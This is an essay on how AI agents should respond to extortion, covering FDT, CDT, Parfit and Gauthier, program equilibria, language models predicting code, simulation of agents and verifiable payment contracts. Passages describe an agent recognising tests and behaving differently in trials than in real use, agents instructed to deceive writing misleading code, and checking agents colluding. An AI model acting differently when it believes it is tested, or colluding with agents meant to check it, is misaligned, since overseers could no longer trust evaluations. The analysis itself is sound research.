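A lone refuser can't shift the base rate, but an AI agent may have many copies that make the same choice. A company can sell the same system to thousands of customers, and if the copies reason in the same way, they will all refuse or all pay. Topper makes the general point that identical agents are a much more realistic assumption for software than for people, since programs are easy to duplicate. An updateless agent that recognises this should ask what would happen if every agent running its procedure adopted the same policy.

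Suppose that a share s of all targets run the procedure and that 90% of the rest pay. If the procedure's answer is to pay, at least 90% of all targets pay, the researcher threatens everyone, and each payer loses $100 million. If its answer is to refuse, the payment rate falls to

0.9(1 − s).

The payment rate drops below 60% once s, the share of targets running the procedure, exceeds one third. If a fifth of targets run it, their refusals leave the rate at 72%, so the threats continue and each refuser loses $150 million. If two-fifths run it, the rate falls to 54% and the threats stop. An updateless agent should therefore pay in the first case and refuse in the second, even if threateners can't tell it apart from other targets.

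On this reply, the threatener does not need to foresee what the individual target will do. He still has to learn that targets in general have become less likely to pay, and until he does, refusing costs each agent an extra $50 million per threat. Suppose each agent would receive twelve threats over its working life if everyone paid. Paying them all would cost $1.2 billion, so refusing costs less only if the threats stop before the eighth. Threateners may also learn slowly, because if neither side makes a refusal public, only the threatener who was refused learns of it, and the others keep relying on the old rate of payment.

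The agents must also be making the same choice. In Topper's simulation, two FDT agents were certain to act alike only if they had received the same signal, since a decision function may give different outputs for different inputs. Deployed copies of an AI system would have different owners, different amounts of money and different messages from threateners, and some may find a reason to treat their own case as an exception. If two-fifths of targets run the procedure but a quarter of those pay anyway, the payment rate rises from 54% to 64% and the threats resume.

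An agent therefore has to estimate how many others will decide as it does, and this again requires working out what depends on its own algorithm. It can lose money by guessing too high or too low. If it believes that two-fifths of targets share its procedure when only one-fifth do, it refuses and loses $150 million, when paying would have cost $100 million. If it wrongly believes that only one-fifth do, every agent that shares the procedure pays $100 million to a threatener that a joint refusal would have deterred.

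Owners may not want to stay in the group, either. A copy can't depart alone from a procedure it shares, but its owner can replace it with an agent that pays. That owner keeps the group's protection as long as few others do the same, and loses less if a stray threat arrives. If many owners do so, the refusers' share falls below a third and the protection ends for everyone. The owners then face a prisoner's dilemma that their agents' updateless reasoning doesn't solve.

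### Threateners who never examine the target

In mass extortion, a threatener sends the same demand to many targets without predicting how any one of them will respond. Ransomware can work this way, displaying its demand automatically on whatever machines it reaches. The operator only needs enough victims to pay, and a refusal may cost him almost nothing.

The base-rate calculation changes considerably when the threatener loses little from a refusal. The next table still uses a $100 million demand and assumes that 90% of the targets outside the group would pay. It varies only the threatener's loss when a target refuses.

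| Threatener's loss from a refusal ($ million) | Payment rate above which he profits | Share of targets that must jointly refuse to deter him |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 60% | 33% |
| 50 | 33% | 63% |
| 10 | 9% | 90% |
| 1 | 1% | 99% |

A group of agents with nine-tenths of the market could all refuse a threatener in the last row and still receive every threat. Each of them would do better to pay, provided that payment ends the harm. An updateless agent that understood its situation would pay, so its behavior would look the same as that of an agent that knew no decision theory.

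Threatening everyone doesn't always defeat refusers, though. It is profitable only if enough targets pay to cover the cost of those that don't. If the researcher released his virus against a population in which 10% paid, he would lose $125 million per release on average. He could keep going out of stubbornness or in the hope of wearing the refusers down, but that would be a commitment of his own. The ordinary mass extortionist has made no such commitment, and he skips examining his targets because it isn't worth the expense.

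A threatener who examines a target perfectly before making a threat avoids a failure whenever the target would refuse. If 90% of targets pay, this saves him on average a tenth of what a failure costs. The researcher, who would lose $150 million from a failure, should be willing to spend up to $15 million studying each target's code. A threatener who would lose $1 million should spend no more than $100,000, and one who would lose $100 no more than $10. So the threateners with the least to lose from a refusal are also the least likely to find out beforehand that a target will refuse.

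A refuser therefore benefits from being easy to examine. Access to its source code is of little use if checking it takes a skilled researcher several weeks, whereas a threatener might be able to look up a publicly recorded asset freeze in minutes. Even that may not help against a threatener who loses nothing when a threat fails, since he has no reason to check.

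## The case that refusing is irrational unless the agent is bound

A threatener who foresees a refusal will usually leave the target alone, but he can misjudge the target or act carelessly. The target must then choose between meeting the demand and suffering a larger harm, and many causal decision theorists think it should meet the demand. They agree that it is good to be an agent that refuses, but they hold that refusing is irrational once the threat has been made. On their view, a rational agent can get the benefit of being an agent that refuses only if something binds it beforehand.

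The blogger Bentham's Bulldog defends this view in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026) with the example of a blackmailer who approaches only people he expects to pay him $100. Before he chooses his victims, it is better to be someone who won't pay, but once he has approached someone, paying $100 is a cheap way for that person to avoid ruin.

### When the threat has already arrived

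Schwarz describes a target that could avert ruin by paying a blackmailer $1. The blackmailer can err, so even an FDT agent may receive the demand. The target is also certain that it will never face a similar situation again, so refusing can't discourage anyone else and brings only ruin. If the target weren't certain of this, a CDT agent might refuse too, to protect its reputation. FDT's defenders answer that blackmailers rarely approach agents that refuse, and Schwarz replies that "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table." He concedes that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises.

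Schwarz also disputes the claim that FDT agents get more of what they want, because it depends on which agents one compares. Among agents that have received the demand, CDT agents lose $1 and FDT agents face ruin. Over a lifetime, FDT agents may do better, and he accepts that this comparison makes sense for an engineer who wants to build a high-scoring agent. But an engineer would be wise not to build an FDT agent in a world where someone punishes such agents. To test rationality, he prefers to compare results across many decision problems, however the agent came to face them.

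Another of his objections is that an FDT agent considers not only its own disposition but also what would follow if FDT itself gave a different answer, which could change what other followers of the theory did. Suppose a man knows that having children would make him miserable, and believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, the man would probably not exist. He would rather be miserable than not exist, so FDT recommends that he have children. A CDT agent in his place stays childless and has a better life.

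*A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), by the philosopher William MacAskill, describes a case without a threatener. An agent must take one of two open boxes. The left box holds a bomb that will burn the agent to death, and the right box is empty but costs $100 to take. A predictor who died long ago placed the bomb because her simulation of the agent took the right box. If the simulation had taken the left box, she would have left both boxes empty. She errs once in a trillion trillion cases. The agent is the last person in the universe, so its choice can't influence anyone else.

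FDT recommends the left box, since an agent disposed to take it would almost certainly have found it empty and saved $100. On these numbers, FDT tells the agent to burn unless it values its life at more than $100 trillion trillion. MacAskill thinks this violates a basic principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, which says that an agent that knows exactly what each act will lead to should choose the one with the best result. An agent that refuses to pay in the virus example also violates the principle, because it knows that paying would cost it less.

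### The best act and the best disposition

MacAskill argues that the two sides disagree because they are evaluating different things. Philosophers judge acts, but they also judge characters, motives and sets of rules. Checkmate wins a game of chess, but a player who thinks only about checkmate will play badly, and does better with rules of thumb such as keeping the queen back early on. Similarly, an agent might do best over its life by following a procedure that sometimes picks the worse act.

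MacAskill proposes Global CDT, which applies CDT's standard separately to acts, dispositions and anything else one can evaluate. In a prisoner's dilemma, defecting is the right act, but the right disposition may be to cooperate, for instance if other players can recognise cooperators. MacAskill says the same applies to blackmail. A target should become an agent that refuses, and if a threat comes anyway, its refusal is a wrong act that results from the right disposition. He sees no paradox in this, because the act and the disposition are different things.

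Derek Parfit separated the rationality of acquiring a disposition from the rationality of acting on it in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) and again in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* (2001). In his example, two people share a desert island and can read each other's dispositions. One always carries out his threats, and he uses a bomb to make the other his slave. The other's only escape is to become a threat-ignorer, who disregards threats whatever the consequences. This works until the bomb's owner, in a momentary lapse, threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut. The threat-ignorer refuses and they both die. Parfit thinks that it was rational to become a threat-ignorer and irrational to keep the coconut.

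Parfit takes the same view of Schelling's answer to armed robbery. A robber threatens to start killing a man's children unless the man opens his safe, and he may kill the whole family anyway to avoid being caught. The man takes a drag that makes him temporarily insane. The robber sees that threats are now pointless and that the man can't call the police, so he has less reason to kill anyone. Taking the drug is rational, but under its influence the man burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. The robber has already seen him take the drug, so burning them achieves nothing. Parfit finds it hard to believe that such an act is rational merely because it comes from a useful state of mind.

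### Gauthier on promises and threats

Parfit was arguing against David Gauthier, who held that an act is rational if it results from a disposition that is in the agent's interest. Gauthier wanted to show that keeping a promise can be rational even when breaking it would be better for the agent, because other people won't make agreements with someone they expect to cheat. Parfit's island example applies this reasoning to threats. By Parfit's account, Gauthier at first accepted that the threat-ignorer should let himself die, and later revised his view. Parfit distinguishes three versions of Gauthier's view, which give different answers in the virus example if the researcher has released the virus by mistake against an agent disposed to refuse.

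| Refusing is rational if the disposition to refuse… | If this is the first threat the agent could have faced | If the disposition has already deterred one identical threat |
|---|---|---|
| was a reasonable one to acquire | Refuse | Refuse |
| has made the agent better off overall | Pay | Refuse |
| is making the agent better off now | Pay | Pay |

Refusing costs the agent $50 million more than paying. Under the second version, an agent that has already saved $100 million by deterring an earlier threat should therefore still refuse. The last row assumes no future threatener will learn what the agent did.

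An updateless agent gives the answers in the first row because it follows the policy that looked best before it knew about the mistake. Soares and Fallenstein credit Gauthier with policy selection. According to Parfit, Gauthier had abandoned the version closest to theirs because of what it implied about threats.

The second version also separates keeping a promise from refusing a demand. A hitchhiker who pays the driver $1,000 on reaching town is far better off than if the driver had left him in the desert. A refuser facing its first threat has gained nothing from its disposition, which was supposed to prevent the threat. Gauthier came to treat promises and threats differently. According to MacIntosh (2013), his 1984 theory justified both keeping assurances and intending to retaliate if deterrence fails, whereas the theory in *Assure and Threaten* (1994) justified only keeping assurances.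 MacIntosh argues that both theories in fact justify the same acts as the ordinary theory, which judges an act by whether it advances the agent's aim.

The third version avoids the death on the island, but it also lets the hitchhiker break his promise once he is safe in town, which Gauthier wanted to rule out.

Gauthier originally argued for his view from the standard theory that an act is rational if it is expectably best for the agent. He reasoned that people would be better off accepting his view, so accepting it is rational under the standard theory. Parfit reports Shelly Kagan's objection that if the standard theory is true, Gauthier's view is false, and if the standard theory is false, it cannot support his view.

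Kagan's objection also works against anyone who defends FDT on the ground that a CDT agent would rebuild itself to refuse. It does not answer Soares and Fallenstein's different complaint, that CDT recommends replacing itself and that the replacement it recommends is unsatisfactory. Parfit would answer the first part by saying that the standard theory has not failed, because it recommends acquiring the useful disposition and implies only that acting on it is not rational.

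### A capacity to bind oneself

If paying is the rational act after a threat, a rational agent that wants to refuse needs some way to stop its later self from choosing freely. In his 1990 study, Edward McClennen thought that a rational agent could be resolute, carrying out a plan even when one of its steps has become harmful. Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne argued in 2004 that ideally rational agents need a further capacity, which they called binding.

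*Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, a 2022 post by Schwarz, discusses the proposal by Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne. An agent that binds itself turns its later self into an automaton that executes the plan without weighing its information and goals. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne showed that this would help in several puzzles involving infinity, and Schwarz has some sympathy with their conclusion. Christopher Meacham had compared it to the claim that ideally rational agents need a capacity to randomise, which he thought clearly false. Schwarz accepts that claim too.

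On Schwarz's account, a bound agent that refuses does not choose irrationally, because it no longer chooses anything. Parfit rejects the excuse that a threat-ignorer can't bring himself to hand over the coconut. He says people could have acted otherwise, in the sense that matters, if only their own desires or dispositions stopped them. A frozen bank account is a better excuse, since the obstacle lies outside the agent. Schwarz and Parfit therefore seem to disagree about an agent that has rewritten its code to refuse. For Schwarz it is executing a plan, but for Parfit it may still be acting irrationally.

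Binding oneself before an expected threat is uncontroversial. It is less clear whether to do so when no particular threat is expected. In the standard version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor's closed box holds $1 million or nothing, and the other box holds $1,000. The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn recommends binding oneself in advance to take only the closed box. Schwarz replies with Newcomb's Revenge, in which the predictor fills the closed box only for agents who would have taken both boxes in the original problem. Everyone should take both boxes here, but agents with Spohn's disposition get $1,000 and the others get $1,001,000. Schwarz says that without more information about the world, nobody can tell which disposition pays better.

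The equivalent for extortion would be a vandal who attacks agents because he predicts they would refuse a demand. Where such vandals are common, agents do better if they are known to pay. Yudkowsky and Soares exclude cases like this by claiming an advantage for FDT only in "fair" problems, where the outcome depends only on the agent's behaviour in the problem at hand. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Bentham's Bulldog's post says that someone can invent a world that punishes the followers of any theory. Schwarz thinks Newcomb's original problem is no fairer than his revenge version. But ordinary extortion meets the fairness condition, because extortionists want to know what the target would do if they threatened it. They also want money, and they get none by attacking a refuser.

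Schwarz also describes making an agent refuse by changing what it wants. A CDT agent with enough pride would rather suffer the harm than submit, so refusing has the better consequences by its own values. In the virus example, the agent must value not submitting at more than $50 million to refuse the $100 million demand, and even then the researcher could ask for less. An agent that values not submitting at $60 million would still pay $89 million, because the payment and the lost pride total $149 million and the virus would cost it $150 million.

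Pride makes an agent refuse every demand only if the agent values that pride at the full $150 million or more. An agent that proud would accept the virus rather than hand over $1, even if the researcher had picked the agent at random. This resembles the behaviour that Schwarz calls insane in an FDT agent, but the proud agent gets the outcome it prefers.

### Replies to the separation of act and disposition

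Some defenders of FDT deny that the best act and the best disposition can differ for an agent that others predict perfectly. If the predictor never errs, only payers receive demands, and no refuser ever has to refuse. One commenter on Schwarz's 2018 post argued that most cases where FDT does worse are therefore logically impossible. Schwarz answered that his cases all allow for error. Making the target transparent does not rule out error either. Parfit's threat-ignorer was transparent and still received a threat, because the man with the bomb had a lapse.

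In *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions*, a LessWrong discussion of Parfit's example, one participant argues that if "rational" means arranging for the best expected winning, the rational act and the rational disposition do not differ. That definition still leaves open when to calculate the expectation. A policy of refusing has the better expected result before the virus is out, but paying does afterward.

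In a reply to MacAskill's post, the AI researcher Abram Demski says he thinks that anyone who poses a decision problem should have in mind a definite way of putting agents into it, and should judge agents by how they do under that whole procedure. For the bomb, the procedure includes all the cases in which the predictor is right and the left box is empty. UDT does best by this test, which uses the agent's beliefs before it sees the bomb. MacAskill doesn't find it compelling to judge a choice by how the agent does in possible worlds that it isn't in. Their disagreement about rationality is over which standpoint to judge from, so better predictions or more accurate arithmetic would not settle it.

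Elias Schmied suggests a way around it in *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as “commitment theory”* (2026). He treats FDT and UDT as theories of what an agent should commit to, and leaves the question of which acts are rational to ordinary decision theory. Everyone agrees that an agent should commit to refusing before an accurate predictor considers blackmailing it. An agent should therefore make one general commitment, as early as possible, to do whatever it would have been good to commit to. If a threat comes anyway, the agent can admit that paying would be better for it and still refuse, out of something like loyalty to its past self. Schmied claims that this gives the same practical advice as FDT without claiming that refusing is rational.

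The drawback of the commitment reading is that "rational" keeps its ordinary meaning, and refusing remains irrational. Wei Dai objected that accepting this means giving up too early on a theory under which an agent can always do what is rational. Schmied himself thinks the commitment reading ultimately fails.

In *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics* (2026), Schmied identifies cases that prior commitment can't cover. An AI that someone blackmails as soon as it is created has had no chance to commit to anything, yet under FDT it should refuse. Schmied thinks refusing makes sense only with some unusual claim about reality, such as that other branches of reality exist in which the agent's refusal prevents the blackmail, or that the agent may be an abstract computation that determines whether the blackmail happens.

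According to Schmied, humans can mostly ignore such cases because nobody has predicted their earlier selves closely enough for it to matter. AI agents, however, can't rely on that. In Retro Blackmail, for example, the researcher has a copy of the agent's code from before the agent could commit.

### What a designer has to decide

A developer usually chooses an agent's design before any threat exists. Soares and Fallenstein observe that CDT recommends building agents that refuse. A developer who follows this advice isn't using updateless reasoning, because she has no threat to disregard and her design will causally affect the threatener's later prediction. Followers of CDT and FDT could therefore build the same agent and disagree only about whether its refusal is rational. MacAskill adds that the best design will be messier than any of these theories, because it depends on the agent's surroundings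 and computing power.

The developer binds the agent, in Schwarz's sense, if she builds in a fixed rule against paying, because the agent then follows the rule whatever it believes about the threatener. An agent that works out its own policy is not bound in this way, because its answer changes with the facts. If the researcher were only guessing, for example, an updateless agent would pay, while an agent with the rule would still refuse and lose more on average.

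| Design | What happens when the demand arrives | What would lead to payment |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule against paying | The agent executes the rule | Someone changes the rule |
| CDT agent with strong pride | It compares consequences, including the shame of submitting | The harm exceeds the demand by more than its pride is worth |
| Updateless agent | It follows the policy that looked best in advance | The threatener predicts too poorly for refusal to be worthwhile |
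| CDT agent with a frozen account | It would choose to pay but can't | It regains access to the money |

The philosophical dispute has practical consequences if the owner can overrule the agent. Suppose an owner who accepts CDT has an agent that refuses to pay, and he learns of the virus after its release. Paying is now the smaller loss for him too, so he overrides the agent and pays. A researcher who expects this will predict the owner's choice and ignore the agent's code. To deter the researcher, the owner must either be willing to refuse or put the money beyond his own reach as well as the agent's.

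If the threatener made his prediction before the developer chooses a design, a CDT developer has no reason to build a refuser because of that threat, since nothing she does now can change the prediction. An FDT developer has a reason if the threatener predicted her by reproducing her reasoning. But MacAskill points out that most predictors don't work this way. In his example, a predictor knows only that Scots tend to take one box in Newcomb's problem and the English tend to take two. FDT treats this as a mere correlation and gives the same advice as CDT. If the threatener assumed that the new agent will pay because an older product with a different decision procedure did, both developers should let the new agent pay.

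## How much a threatener can learn about an AI agent's decisions

A threatener needs to predict whether a target would pay, but doesn't need to know the target's reasons. Before the researcher releases his virus, he wants to know whether this agent would send $100 million after receiving his message. An updateless agent, a CDT agent with enough pride and an agent with a fixed rule against paying would all refuse, so he can treat them alike and could predict all three correctly without knowing any decision theory.

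Some refusals are harder to predict than others. An updateless agent's answer depends on how accurately it believes the threatener can predict it, so the threatener also has to find out what the agent believes about him. How well he can do this depends on whether he can read the agent's program, run a copy of it, or only look at its past behaviour and promises.

### Reading the program

Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, considered a game in which each player gives a program to a computer. The computer runs all the programs and lets each one read the others as text. In the prisoner's dilemma, both players can submit this program:

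```
if other_program == my_program:
    cooperate
else:
    defect
```

Two copies of the program cooperate, so each player gets 2 in Soares and Fallenstein's version of the game. If one player submits a different program, the other player's copy defects, and the first player gets at most 1. The two copies form a program equilibrium, a set of programs in which no player can do better by changing only their own program. If programs can't be read, the only equilibrium of a single prisoner's dilemma is for both players to defect.

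Tennenholtz also proved that a program equilibrium can produce any achievable outcome that gives each player at least his threat point, the most he can secure when the others try to minimize his payoff. In the virus example, the worst the researcher can do is release the virus, and the agent's best reply is to pay, so its threat point is a loss of $100 million. The researcher can always get 0 by doing nothing. Program equilibria can therefore produce an outcome in which he never releases the virus, but also one in which he releases it and the agent pays. Readable programs make it possible, but not certain, that the agent will deter the researcher by refusing to pay.

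Comparing texts is also fragile, because a single extra space makes two programs count as different even if they behave identically. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, call this field open-source game theory and study programs that search for proofs about each other. One of them, DUPOC ("defect unless proof of cooperation"), cooperates only if it finds a proof of at most k characters that its opponent will cooperate with it. Another, CUPOD, cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. Two copies of DUPOC cooperate if k is large enough, even though each needs a proof that the other will cooperate. This follows from a theorem in logic about statements that are true if they can be proved.

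The limit on proof length can change the outcome. CUPOD cooperates with a program that always defects if the limit is 10 characters, because no proof of the defection is that short, but it finds a proof and defects if the limit is a billion. A threatener who can't finish his analysis also needs a default. If he releases the virus only after establishing that the agent will pay, he leaves alone an agent whose code he can't understand, but if he releases it unless he can establish that the agent will refuse, he threatens that agent.

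It can be hard to work out how even two simple programs will act against each other. Critch and colleagues left open what happens when DUPOC meets CUPOD, and *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) showed that when both have the same limit, DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) describes a 2013 tournament in which programs received each other's source code. Attempts to analyse the code did so badly that the top three places went to programs that ignored it and played at random.

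Most current AI agents have no such program to read. They run on neural networks, whose behaviour comes from millions or billions of numbers called weights. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) explains that the weights have no structure that another agent could interpret, and that different weights can produce the same behaviour. A threatener who steals the weights has most of what determines the agent's choices, but he can't look up how it responds to a ransom demand. Tennenholtz's comparison still works on weights, but it shows only whether two files are identical. The threatener can, however, read the ordinary code around the model, such as a rule in the payment software that rejects large transfers.

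### Language models that read programs

A threatener can now have a language model read such code. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave twelve models the Python code of 239 strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. They checked the answers by running the strategies, then repeated the test with every name in the code replaced by a meaningless string, so that the models couldn't rely on labels.

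| Model | Correct on original code | Correct on code with scrambled names |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 87.6% | 84.2% |
| Kimi K2 | 86.7% | 83.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 85.1% | 83.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.6% | 83.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 (7B) | 75.1% | 65.6% |

Kimi K2, GPT-4.1 and Qwen were told to reason step by step. Without that instruction, Qwen's score on the original code was 56.4%.

All the scores in the table are above the 60% at which refusing becomes worthwhile in the virus example, and newer models would probably do better. But the strategies were short programs, and the models only had to predict how each would act against one very simple opponent. They were also less accurate on strategies that act partly at random. An overall score doesn't show whether a model more often mistakes payers for refusers or refusers for payers.

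In a second experiment, agents built on Kimi K2 wrote programs to play against each other in the repeated prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game. In the Coin Game, players move around a grid and can gain one point by taking a coin that makes the opponent lose two. Each match had ten stages, and from the second on, an agent could read its opponent's previous program before writing its own. Some agents were told only to maximise their score, some to do so without deception, and some to deceive where it helped.

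The agents used what they read. A second model judged that only 9.9% of the programs written after the first stage showed no reaction to the opponent's last program. Only the agents instructed to deceive often wrote programs designed mainly to mislead. They didn't score much better than their opponents, but a threatener who reads a target's code still has to consider that it may have been written to mislead him.

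Lin and colleagues also had a language model read the opponent's program, write a reply, and improve the reply using the game score and automatic error checks. They report that this worked in several simple coordination games and in a foraging game that rewards cooperation. In such games, each player gains when the other understands its program, but a target that would pay a ransom gains by hiding its willingness to pay.

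Glass used plain-English descriptions of strategies instead of programs. In his game, one player reads a description of the other's strategy, then either splits a sum of money equally with them or keeps it all. Claude Opus 4.6 applied the descriptions to make each decision. Seven of the nine strategies took the other player's strategy into account, and all seven kept the money when they faced the one that never shares, so the model recognised that strategy whenever it affected the decision. Glass notes that a language model's judgement, unlike a comparison of texts, holds up when a strategy is reworded, but that the model occasionally misreads a cooperative strategy. His descriptions were accurate because the model acted on whatever they said, whereas a real agent's published policy can differ from what it does.

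### Running a copy

A threatener can learn what an agent does without understanding any of its code. If he has its weights, he can send his message to a copy many times and count how often it pays. If the agent runs on a commercial model, he can often query the same model for a fee.

Suppose the copy refuses in all of 100 trials. If its true payment rate were r, this would happen with probability

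(1 − r)^100,

which falls to 5% when r is about 3%. The threatener can therefore say with 95% confidence that the copy pays no more than about 3% of the time. After 1,000 refusals in a row, the limit would be about 0.3%.

The number of trials a threatener needs depends on how much he would lose if the threat failed. The researcher needs a 60% chance of payment, which four refusals in a row would rule out at the same confidence level. A threatener who would lose only $1 million from a refusal needs a chance of about 1%, so it would take about 300 refusals in a row to deter him.

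Language models usually generate text partly at random, so the same copy may pay in some trials and refuse in others. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (2024) considers a simulator who can learn only the probabilities of an opponent's choices. A target can deter such a simulator without always refusing. If the researcher knows that the agent pays half the time, he expects to lose money by releasing the virus. If he releases it anyway, the agent loses $125 million on average, rather than the $150 million it would lose by always refusing.

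These figures apply only to the copy that the threatener tests. The deployed agent may differ from it in several ways:

- Its owner may have given it private instructions, such as never to pay or to protect certain files at any cost.
- It may have different tools. A copy without a bank account can only state that it would pay, while the real agent may need a second signature.
- It may remember earlier threats, or a conversation in which its owner told it what to do.
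- Its owner may have fine-tuned it, meaning trained it further on other examples.

More trials with the same copy don't reduce any of these uncertainties, since they only repeat the same set-up.

The agent may also recognise that it is being tested. Duclaux and colleagues point out that if a player sees only how a program behaves on some test inputs, the program can behave differently on every other input. Tests therefore deter bad behaviour only if the program can't distinguish them from real use. In their terms, a player has undetectable deviations if it can make its program act differently without changing what its opponent observes. They prove that if both players have undetectable deviations, the only stable outcomes are those of the original game, without programs. In the virus example, the original game has two stable outcomes. Either the researcher releases the virus and the agent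 pays, or he stays away because he expects the agent to refuse. Such tests would give him no reason to expect the agent to refuse.

Updateless reasoning makes this problem worse. If the agent can recognise a trial and the researcher relies on trials alone, the policy that looks best in advance is to refuse in trials and pay when the demand is real. This policy deters the researcher as well as always refusing does, and if he releases the virus anyway, the agent pays $100 million instead of losing $150 million. Soares and Fallenstein's argument for refusing assumed that the prediction starts from the same input as the real choice, but a trial the agent can recognise gives it a different input. A researcher who understands this will ignore refusals in any trial that the agent could have recognised.

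### When simulation helps and whom it helps

Running a copy of an AI agent can benefit both sides. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) gives the example of Alice, who is considering letting an AI system from the company Bobble manage her $100,000 in savings. If the system is honest, she and Bobble share a profit of $50,000. If Bobble has instructed it to steal, Bobble takes all $150,000. Alice expects theft, so she declines.

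Bobble then gives Alice some of the source code, and she can pay a programmer $7,000 to run the system and see what it would do. In the new equilibrium, Alice does this five times out of six and otherwise trusts Bobble without checking. Bobble cheats 7% of the time. On average, Alice gains $16,250 and Bobble gains $25,000. Kovařík and colleagues prove that when distrust of the simulated player is the only obstacle to cooperation, cheap enough simulation allows an equilibrium that is better for both players.

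In other games, simulation does harm. If one player's gain is always the other's loss, only the simulator can benefit. In another game, a founder invites a partner into a business, and the partner would protect his share of the profit with a password. If the founder could simulate the partner, the founder would learn the password and steal the money, so the partner stays out and both are worse off.

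Their results assume that the simulator always chooses his best reply to what he learns, so he would never carry out a threat at a loss to himself. They therefore don't show that simulation encourages extortion. The assumption fits the virus example, where the researcher has no further choice after the release. If he always ran a copy of the agent before deciding whether to release the virus, the agent would do best to refuse, and he would never release it. But if he can skip this check, even when it is free, there is also an equilibrium in which he releases the virus without looking and the agent pays. A threatener may therefore do better if targets believe that he won't look.

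A threatener who can simulate an agent that pays can also find out how much to demand. By halving the range of possible limits with each trial, the threatener could find the CDT agent's limit of $150 million to within $600,000 in eight trials.

### Track records and promises

Without a copy of the agent, a threatener has to rely on the agent's past behavior and statements. A few past refusals are weak evidence, because an agent that has refused three out of three demands could still have a payment rate of up to 63%, at the same 95% confidence level. The record also shows only what became public, so a target that once paid quietly looks the same as one that never paid. The owner may have replaced the model since then.

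Any agent can claim to be updateless and say that it never pays, and an agent that would pay has as much to gain from this claim as one that would refuse. Suppose that 90% of targets would pay, and that every refuser makes the claim but only 80% of payers do. A threatener who hears the claim should then lower its estimate that the target would pay only from 90% to about 88%. Schelling's house buyer had a better signal because he bet that he would not pay more than a set price, and would have lost $5,000 if he did.

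*Empty Commitments* (2026) examines agents that promise things they have no means of doing. An agent without lasting memory might promise never to pay and have no record of the promise the next day. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (2026) tested who could release a model from a promise in a simulated workplace chat. Larger models, and models that reason before answering, dropped promises when anyone directly told them to, while smaller models kept promises even after the recipient released them. The chats were scripted and dealt with office tasks, but if the larger models treated a promise not to pay the same way, a threatener could tell the agent to drop it.

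Seeing the agent's code or weights gives the threatener more evidence about its decisions, but he also has to know that they are real. Kovařík and colleagues warn that the other party could share fake source code or change the code after sharing it. A target that would pay has a reason to deceive the threatener in this way.

### Verifying an agent's commitments

Making an agent easier to read also carries a risk of collusion. In experiments with the prisoner's dilemma, Duclaux and colleagues found that programs cooperated more when they had more information about each other. They regard this partly as a danger, since AI agents that are supposed to check one another could use the information to collude. An owner who lets threateners read an agent's program may also be letting agents it could collude with read it.

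In *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026) propose checking an agent's actions without examining the agent. The parties write a contract in a formal language, which might require, for example, that total spending never exceed €2,000. Before each action the contract covers, the agent must supply a proof that the action complies. A program called the Airlock checks the proof and blocks the action if the proof fails. Finding a proof may be hard, but checking one is easy, so the parties can leave the proving to the agent without having to trust it.

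In the worked example, a travel agency's agent arranges a trip for a family and holds their passport details only through the Airlock. An email tells the agent to send the passport to a stranger's address. The agent tries, and the Airlock rejects the request without needing to detect the trick, because the contract allows only the consulate to receive the passport.

The same design could make a refusal verifiable. An owner could put an account under a contract that allows payments only to listed recipients. A threatener could then use remote attestation, a technique for proving to an outsider which software a machine is running, to confirm that the Airlock is real and that the agent can't pay him, without testing the agent or knowing how it reasons. Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the constraints hold even if the agent is malicious, as long as the proof checker, the Airlock's software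 and the descriptions of the tools are correct. So far they have developed the method for one agent under one contract.

A general rule against extortion payments would be harder to write than a list of recipients, because it has to specify what the default is. The contract can leave that judgement to an "expert", such as a particular language model with a fixed prompt, but a threatener could then try to word his demand so that the expert mistakes it for an ordinary invoice.

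The contract binds the agent externally, so a threatener can't learn from it whether the agent would refuse if it were free to pay. It also doesn't cover money outside the Airlock, so a threatener who can't get money from the agent's account can still send his demand to the owner.

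## What happens when the threatener commits too

The technology that would let an owner prove that an agent can't pay would also let a threatener prove that he can't back down. In the virus example, the researcher reads the agent's code and then picks his best response, so an agent that refuses to pay deters him. Suppose he instead gives the virus to a program that will release it whatever he later learns about the agent, and shows the agent this program. He is then no longer responding to the agent's policy. Each side can read the other perfectly, but this doesn't settle which should give way.

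### The baron and the countess

Armstrong's *The Blackmail Equation* (2010) analyzes a model of this problem that he credits to Yudkowsky. A baron has had an affair with a countess and wants money to keep it secret. Revealing the affair would lower each of their payoffs by 100, and a payment would move 10 from her to him. The baron chooses a tactic, which fixes what he does if she pays and if she doesn't.

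| Baron's tactic | If she pays | If she doesn't | Her best reply | Result for baron, countess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackmail | Silent | Reveal | Pay | +10, −10 |
| Not a word | Silent | Silent | Don't pay | 0, 0 |
| Blabbermouth | Reveal | Reveal | Don't pay | −100, −100 |
| Anti-blackmail | Reveal | Silent | Don't pay | 0, 0 |

The baron assumes that the countess will take his tactic as given, so he picks blackmail and she pays. Revealing the affair would hurt him as much as her, but this doesn't matter because he never has to do it. For the same reason, he could threaten to burn down his own palace.

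Armstrong, using Yudkowsky's term, says the baron has a superior epistemic vantage. The baron chooses his tactic expecting the countess to respond to it, while she treats it as a fact she can't influence. They can't both have this vantage, since each would have to be right that the other takes his or her policy as fixed. If the countess had it, she would commit to never paying, and the baron would keep quiet.

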